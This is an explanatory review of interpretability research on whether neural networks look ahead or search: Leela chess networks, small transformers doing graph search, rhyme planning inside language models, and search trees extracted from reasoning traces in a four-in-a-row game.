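Jenner's forum post about the study, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, drew an objection from a reader who thinks the network recognises patterns several moves long. It might first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8 and cannot escape to g8, and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. Later it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. Like a network that looks ahead, it would need information about h4 and play worse without it. Unlike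 such a network, though, it could not work out an exception it had never encountered.

Jenner replied that the two descriptions lie on a continuum, from memorizing one arrangement of pieces to a general algorithm, and placed Leela somewhere in the middle. The same attention heads work in a wide range of positions, which supports this view. So does Cruz's finding that a head has the same function for the 3rd and 5th moves, although Cruz could not say whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

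In September 2024 the critic published a test on composed chess problems, which tend to look unlike ordinary games. Among 1,895 problems with only one winning move, the network chose the right first move slightly more than half the time. It solved long checkmates more often than short ones. Its value head gave an average winning chance of about 40% when the network had chosen the right move and about 30% when it had not, however long the mate was, whereas a player who had seen the checkmate would be almost certain of winning.

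Jenner answered that these problems are so hard that Leela often finds the first move partly by luck, because the move looks natural. For the same reason, the original study had excluded puzzles that the weaker network could solve. Jenner also thinks it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and reports informally that the mechanisms are much rarer in random positions. The critic accepts that a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead would fit the test results.

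The test is good evidence that Leela doesn't calculate long checkmates to the end. It has less bearing on whether a move two turns ahead influences Leela's choice in more ordinary tactical positions, which is what the interventions measured. A more direct test of the disagreement would leave one tactical pattern out of the value head's training but keep it in the policy head's. The critic proposed this as a thought experiment, to see whether the network would still recognise the resulting checkmates as wins. Jenner doubted it would settle much, because the two heads share most of the network and a narrow pattern might carry over to the value head anyway.

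### Solutions that the last layers reject

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined cases where Leela looks ahead and still plays the wrong move. They fed each layer's activations into the policy head, as if the network ended there, to get a preferred move from each layer. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose slowly from 993 after layer 5 to 1117 after layer 11. From layer 12 it rose faster, to 1356, 1670 and finally 2268. Layer 12 contains the attention head described above, which brings back information about later moves, although much else happens in those layers.

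In many puzzles, a middle or late layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using the original study's difficulty filters, and repeated its three tests on them with similar results. The square of the 3rd move had an unusually large effect. The probe found the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Cutting the single attention weight again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. In one mate-in-two puzzle, this reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The future move still counted in favour of the correct move, but other factors outweighed it.

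The correct moves in these puzzles were mostly checks and captures, and 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. In 68.3% of cases, the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safety, and shifted the activations after layer 13 so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before.

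This shows that caution contributes to the mistakes. But besides recovering solutions that the network had already found, the shift also let it solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Since winning moves in puzzles are so often sacrifices, anything that makes the network bolder will probably raise its score.

Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's own training search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so the training target does not explain the network's mistakes. The value head also did better than the policy on these puzzles. In 97% of them, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose, so even a search one move deep would usually have corrected the mistake.

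### Comparing lines

Looking ahead along a single line of play does not amount to search. Jenner notes that a network could consider one promising line and, if it looked bad, fall back on a safe move without examining where that move leads.

Cruz tested this with positions in which Leela had no clear preference between two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Only about 600 of 4 million puzzles met the conditions. Patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Leela therefore seems to take a later move into account for both candidates rather than only one.

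This can happen without the lines interacting inside the network, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose two moves have 45% each and all others share 10%. If patching lowers the score of one of the two by 1, the other's probability rises to about 63%, although its own score hasn't changed. In most of the positions Cruz examined, the head that carries information back did so separately for each line.

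Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar separation in a newer Leela network. They trained substitute layers that break the computation into small units, many with a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy rook defends this square". For each of the two most likely moves, they listed the 100 units that most influenced its probability. The two lists shared about 13 units, or 7% of the combined list. When the network strongly preferred one move, removing a unit changed later units on the same move's list by 67% on average, and those on the other move's list by only 2%.

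Leela appears to assess its candidate moves in parallel and compare them mainly through their final scores. This meets part of the definition of search used for the Sokoban network, since Leela compares several candidates and chooses the one with the highest score. It is less clear how much each score reflects the predicted outcome of a line, because the direct evidence covers one follow-up move per line, in a few hundred unusual positions.

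One position studied by Lin and colleagues shows how unreliable the scores can be. White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. The network does encode some relevant facts, such as that Black's rook doesn't defend h7. When the researchers changed the activations to indicate that it does, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. But when they removed White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability rose to 91.7%. A program that tried every legal move would find the checkmate with or without that pawn.

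## Search and planning inside transformers

Leela is hard to trace completely because a chess move can be good for many reasons. Finding a path through a small graph is a simpler task, and researchers have worked out most of the algorithm that small transformers learn for it. The graph is a set of numbered nodes joined by one-way connections called edges. The transformer reads a list of the edges, followed by the start node and the goal node, then outputs a path one node at a time.

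A transformer can search within the single pass through its layers that produces each token. It can also write out the steps of a search, because everything it writes becomes input for later passes. The written steps are readable, but the network may choose its answer in some other way. Researchers need probes and interventions, like those they used on Leela, to find a search inside the network.

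### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights to write the path from the root of a tree to a chosen leaf. The training set had 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes, in which each node had at most two children. The network got the whole path right in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The first step is usually the hardest, since the network must pick the right branch at the root before it has written anything.

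The network solves this by working backwards. Suppose the root is 7, the goal is 5, and the edges include 7→3, 7→2, 3→9 and 3→5.

1. Layer 1 copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the 5 in the edge list now also carries the information "from 3". It also copies the goal to the last position, where the network produces its output.
2. Layer 2 looks for the edge that ends at 5 and copies its start, 3, to the last position.
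3. Layer 3 does the same for 3 and finds 7, the root.

The last position now holds the route 7, 3, 5, so the network outputs 3. With six layers, it can climb up to five edges this way.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of a layer's attention head with the same head's output on a different tree. They chose trees with the same node at the height that this layer should have reached. If the head only supplies that node, the swap should not reduce the model's performance, and it had almost no harmful effect for paths of up to five edges.

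On longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial routes at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them to the route from the goal. A linear probe recovered the partial routes with an F1 score of 93%. Replacing the activations at those positions had little or no effect on paths of up to five edges and a clear effect on longer ones. As a fallback, the network favours children that have children of their own. This often helps on long paths, because a leaf that isn't the goal is a dead end.

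This is look-ahead but hardly search, because every node in a tree except the root has only one parent, and a network that climbs from the goal therefore never has to choose between routes. The detailed analysis also covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although the network was trained on shuffled lists.

### When the graphs grow

In a general graph, several edges can lead into the same node, so working backwards may also involve choices. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the next node on a path through such graphs, excluding only those with loops. They measured difficulty by how many steps ahead a network must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

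Performance depended heavily on the training graphs. Most random graphs require a look-ahead of only one or two steps, and a six-layer network trained on them did badly on graphs that required five. The same kind of network was almost perfect on every test after training on graphs in which all look-aheads up to 20 were equally common. When the look-aheads in training went only up to 12, the network could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

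Saparov and colleagues traced how the successful networks do this. At each node's position, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges these sets. If node 1's set extends four steps to node 5, and node 5's set extends four steps further, one merge gives node 1 a reach of eight steps. The reach can therefore double with each layer, although the trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. They found this algorithm in almost all the examples they analysed from the trained networks, but not in a network with random weights.

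With eight layers and a fixed amount of training, the share of runs in which networks learned the algorithm fell towards zero as the maximum number of nodes in the graphs increased. Larger networks did not learn more reliably on graphs of up to 31 nodes. Saparov and colleagues also let networks write out a search step by step. This needed fewer layers, but training still became harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks used more computation to learn the task.

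They conclude that transformers will not learn to search robustly just by getting bigger. The experiments are too small to support this for language models. In the tests with growing graphs, the hidden layers were 16 numbers wide, while Leela stores 768 numbers for each square. They acknowledge that transformers might do better if they were much larger, trained on progressively harder graphs, or built to loop through their layers.

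### How far a given number of layers can see

Ma and Sojoudi studied the problem mathematically in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026). They focused on depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches a dead end, then backtracks and tries another. In a graph with edges 1→2, 2→4, 1→3 and 3→5, a search from 1 to 5 might produce the sequence 1, 2, 4, 2, 1, 3, 5.

Two layers are enough for such a search. One attention head in the second layer gives a high score to the unvisited children of the current node, and another gives a lower score to the node from which the search arrived. The network therefore moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise backtracks. A single layer would have to carry far more information, an amount that grows with the square of the number of nodes when the graph has many edges.

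Further layers let the network check where a branch leads before entering it. With a look-ahead horizon of L, the network first considers unvisited children that are the goal or can reach it within L − 1 steps. If there are any, it moves to the one with the lowest number, and otherwise it follows the ordinary rule. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can have a horizon of

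L = 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³.

Three layers give a horizon of 1 + 2⁰ = 2. At node 1 in the example, the network can then detect that node 3 is one step from the goal, so it writes 1, 3, 5 and avoids the dead end. Ten layers give a horizon of 1 + 2⁷ = 129, because each additional layer doubles the reach, as in the merging algorithm that Saparov and colleagues found. But the network only checks whether a child can reach the goal within the horizon, so it may pick a longer route than necessary.

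This formula describes weights that Ma and Sojoudi constructed by hand, and they do not prove that training would produce them. In their construction, every token can receive information from later tokens, unlike in most language models, and graphs with more nodes require wider layers.

The proof about learning concerns only the two-layer network, which writes out an ordinary depth-first search. It assumes that the first layer already works and covers training only for the part of the second layer that decides where to attend. The training examples all show the same search on one graph shape, with the nodes renumbered in every possible way. From suitable starting weights, an idealised form of gradient descent brings the error towards zero on every graph with the same number of nodes, including graphs with loops. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the network eventually made valid moves in all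 64,325 test positions.

An earlier paper, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), dealt with trees, where retracing steps is unnecessary. The new proof shows that gradient descent can find the search procedure when much of the network is already in place. This is consistent with the difficulties that Saparov and colleagues found, because their networks had to learn every layer from scratch.

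A network that passes information only between neighbouring cells, such as a VIN with 3×3 kernels, needs about 129 iterations to cover the distance that this construction covers in ten layers. But a recurrent network can run for more iterations on a larger problem without new weights, as the Sokoban network does when it gets thinking steps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot extend its internal search this way and has to write intermediate steps instead. Running longer does not guarantee success, since the Sokoban network's path signals faded on large boards.

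### Learning to write out A\* search

*Beyond A\** (2024) describes Searchformer, a transformer trained on records of A\* searches. A\* repeatedly examines the position with the lowest sum of the path length to reach it and the estimated path length from there to the goal. Each training example contained a planning task, a log of A\*'s steps and the best plan, all written as tokens. Given a new task, the trained network writes its own search log and then a plan.

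The researchers then fine-tuned the network to write shorter logs that still led to an optimal plan. The final version used fewer search steps than the A\* program whose logs it had first imitated. Unlike an MCTSnet, Searchformer has no simulator and has to predict the result of every step itself. Taking fewer steps does not necessarily reduce computation, because the network makes a full pass through its layers for every token, while a step of ordinary A\* requires little work.

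### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models are trained mainly to predict the next token of ordinary text, so any internal planning would have to emerge because it helps with that task. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for what they call latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes the model to produce it, and that representation must also shape the words leading up to it. Neither condition requires the model to compare alternatives, so latent planning need not involve search.

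Rhyming couplets are a natural test of planning. A model could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used substitute layers like those in Lin and colleagues' chess study. These layers contained 30 million units called features, and the researchers traced how the features affect one another.

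One prompt began with a line ending in "grab it", about a carrot. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like". When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote different words leading up to "habit".

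In another test, they suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green". This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. For example, after a line ending in "fall", it wrote "And all the world is wet and green".

These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. They also show that the model had two candidate words available in advance, but not how it chose between them. The experiment with "green" suggests that the model will write towards an active word even if that word doesn't rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the model doesn't always plan or because the substitute layers lack the relevant features. They chose their examples from successful cases, and their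 method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Information that a model has but does not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyme at the end of the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than a probe at the first word of the second line, so information about the coming rhyme was present before the line began.

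To test whether the models use it, they applied activation patching, as in the Leela study. For a first line ending in "fright", for instance, they replaced the activations at one position with those from a line ending in "fear" and checked whether the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often this worked when they replaced the activations in every layer.

| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
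| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma model relied on the activations at the line break. In the other 13 models, replacing those activations worked at most 7% of the time, even where the probe had detected the rhyme. These models can still rhyme by attending back to the first line when the rhyme is due.

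In the largest Gemma model, replacing a single layer at the line break redirected up to 63% of rhymes. Information about the rhyme moves there from the last word at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. Changing only what those heads carried from the last word redirected 57%. These estimates are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, but a separate test with steering vectors, which push activations towards a chosen rhyme, supported the same conclusion. Ma and Rui report that *What's the plan?* (2026) also used steering vectors and found that most open models of up to 30 billion weights rely on the last word.

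Even the result for Gemma is weaker than what Lindsey and colleagues found. It shows where the model gets the sound of the rhyme, but not that the model has chosen a particular word or adapts the rest of the line to fit it.

### Does a small model commit early?

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) used features like those in the Claude study to examine two much smaller models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean an early decision that later layers do not correct. In the main example, Gemma had to supply only the last word of a four-line poem. Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and injected one for "around". Doing this at the final token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46%. It had virtually no effect at any other position.

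The paper first appeared in April 2026 and presented this as a replication of the planning in Claude. A correction in July withdrew that part of the claim because further tests showed that the line break has no causal effect in these two models. The position that does have an effect comes directly before the rhyme, so the experiment shows how the model picks its next word but does not show that it picked the word a line in advance.

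Jacopin tried six other methods of redirecting Gemma's rhymes, including steering vectors and replacing activations, and all of them failed completely. This may be because of where Jacopin applied them. Jacopin replaced activations at the end of the prompt, whereas Ma and Rui replaced them at the last word of the first line and redirected 37% of rhymes in an even smaller Gemma model.

The evidence for early commitment is somewhat better. When Jacopin injected a contradictory feature into Gemma's last few layers, at up to twice the strength of the original one, the output did not change. In Leela, by contrast, the last layers often override a correct move that earlier layers favored. Jacopin also suggests that a model needs more than 16 layers to retain a rhyme, because candidate rhymes faded before the last layer of the 16-layer Llama but persisted in the 26-layer Gemma. The two models also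 differ in training and design, and the correction calls this idea only a hypothesis.

### What changes with scale

Hanna and Ameisen compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, starting with a task that requires very little foresight. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if it will then write "accountant". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always chose "a". Accuracy on examples that needed "an" rose with size and passed 80% only in the model with 14 billion weights.

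In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching such features off made the models choose "an" less often. Making them five times as strong corrected many of the mistakes, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. The effect was much weaker when the researchers prevented the features from influencing later ones. This suggests that the planned word acts partly through separate features for choosing the article, not only through a direct association with "an".

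A similar pattern appeared when models had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number. Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". The results were weaker for the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

The results on couplets were largely negative. The largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened features for a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features do influence a word several tokens away.

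To check whether the rest of the line had adapted to the new rhyme, the researchers removed its last word and had the model fill it in while they continued to steer it towards that rhyme. The model was no more likely to produce the rhyme after the altered line than after the original one. It carried the sound forward without preparing the line for a suitable word. In a small minority of couplets, the researchers did find features for a specific word that appeared to prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

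Size alone does not explain the differences between models. Hanna and Ameisen found that models within one family improved with size, but in Ma and Rui's tests, a Gemma model with 27 billion weights used the line break while a Llama model with 70 billion did not.

These negative results don't establish a limit for current systems, because the open models are far less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was already a lightweight model in 2024. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why newer training methods might encourage more planning. When a model learns to predict existing text, wrongly predicting "a" does little harm, because the model sees the correct "an" before making its next prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

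### Search trees in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a long text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In a game, a trace may contain passages such as "if I play here, the opponent will block there", which look like branches of a search tree. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use these branches to choose their moves.

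Chen and colleagues held a tournament in which 27 model versions played 1,404 games of four-in-a-row. Players take turns filling any empty square on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers then analysed 9,696 traces from the 14 versions whose full reasoning they could read, including models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM families and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5 and Claude models also played, but their providers release only summaries of the reasoning.

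GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves mentioned in the trace. A person also converted 140 of the traces by hand, and GPT-5's trees were about 96% similar to the handmade ones.

Models that wrote larger trees tended to win more games. With the same weights, GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger trees and won more at a higher reasoning setting. Breadth seemed to matter more than depth. Models that considered more first moves tended to win more often, but among models that considered equally many, those that looked further ahead did not. The comparison covers only 14 versions, and breadth and depth tended to rise together, so a benefit from depth would be hard to detect.

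The deepest line in a trace averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, depending on the model, counting both players' moves. An earlier study estimated that people look four to six moves ahead in the same game, and further as they gain skill. The two figures are not directly comparable because researchers inferred the human depth from the moves people chose, whereas the depth for language models includes only what they wrote down. A model might also look ahead within a single pass, as Leela does, without recording it in the trace.

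### Deep lines with little influence

Chen and colleagues then compared two ways of predicting each move from the tree. Both score positions with a formula that counts patterns such as three in a row. The full-tree method scores the final position in every line of play and works back, assuming each player picks the best continuation for themselves. The short-sighted method scores only the position right after each candidate move.

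Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5, but the trace includes a reply that reduces it to −2. Move B leads to a position worth 3, and the only reply in the trace reduces it to 2. A player who uses the full tree will choose B, while a short-sighted player will choose A.

The short-sighted method predicted the moves better for every model with enough usable traces. When only one method was right, it was the short-sighted one 1,236 times and the full-tree one 512 times. Earlier research on people had found the opposite. However, the scoring formula already counts the opponent's threats, so even the short-sighted method partly accounts for what could happen next. The models that won more often also appeared to give those threats more weight.

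To test whether the traces affected the moves, the researchers deleted parts of three models' traces and had each model choose again. In every test below, they also removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision. Removing only those paragraphs changed at most 2.1% of moves.

| Part of the trace removed | Share of moves that changed, by model |
| --- | --- |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
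| Everything about the most discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Only the deeper lines about the chosen move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| None of the analysis of the chosen move | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

Removing the discussion of the chosen move often changed the model's choice, so the written reasoning does affect it. But when the model already had the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences, restoring the deeper lines of play made a difference of at most 2.1 percentage points.

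Writing the deeper lines may still have helped. The models wrote the original traces with all of this analysis available, so a deep line may have influenced a later paragraph that was not deleted. The experiment shows that the models did not need to reread the deep lines to make the final choice. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deep lines may even be sensible if a model's predictions become less reliable further ahead, as MuZero's do.

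The results come from one game and mostly from models released in 2025, and the causal test covers only three of those models. These results are a reason not to treat a written search tree as a record of how a model decided, but they do not show how deeply the strongest current models search.
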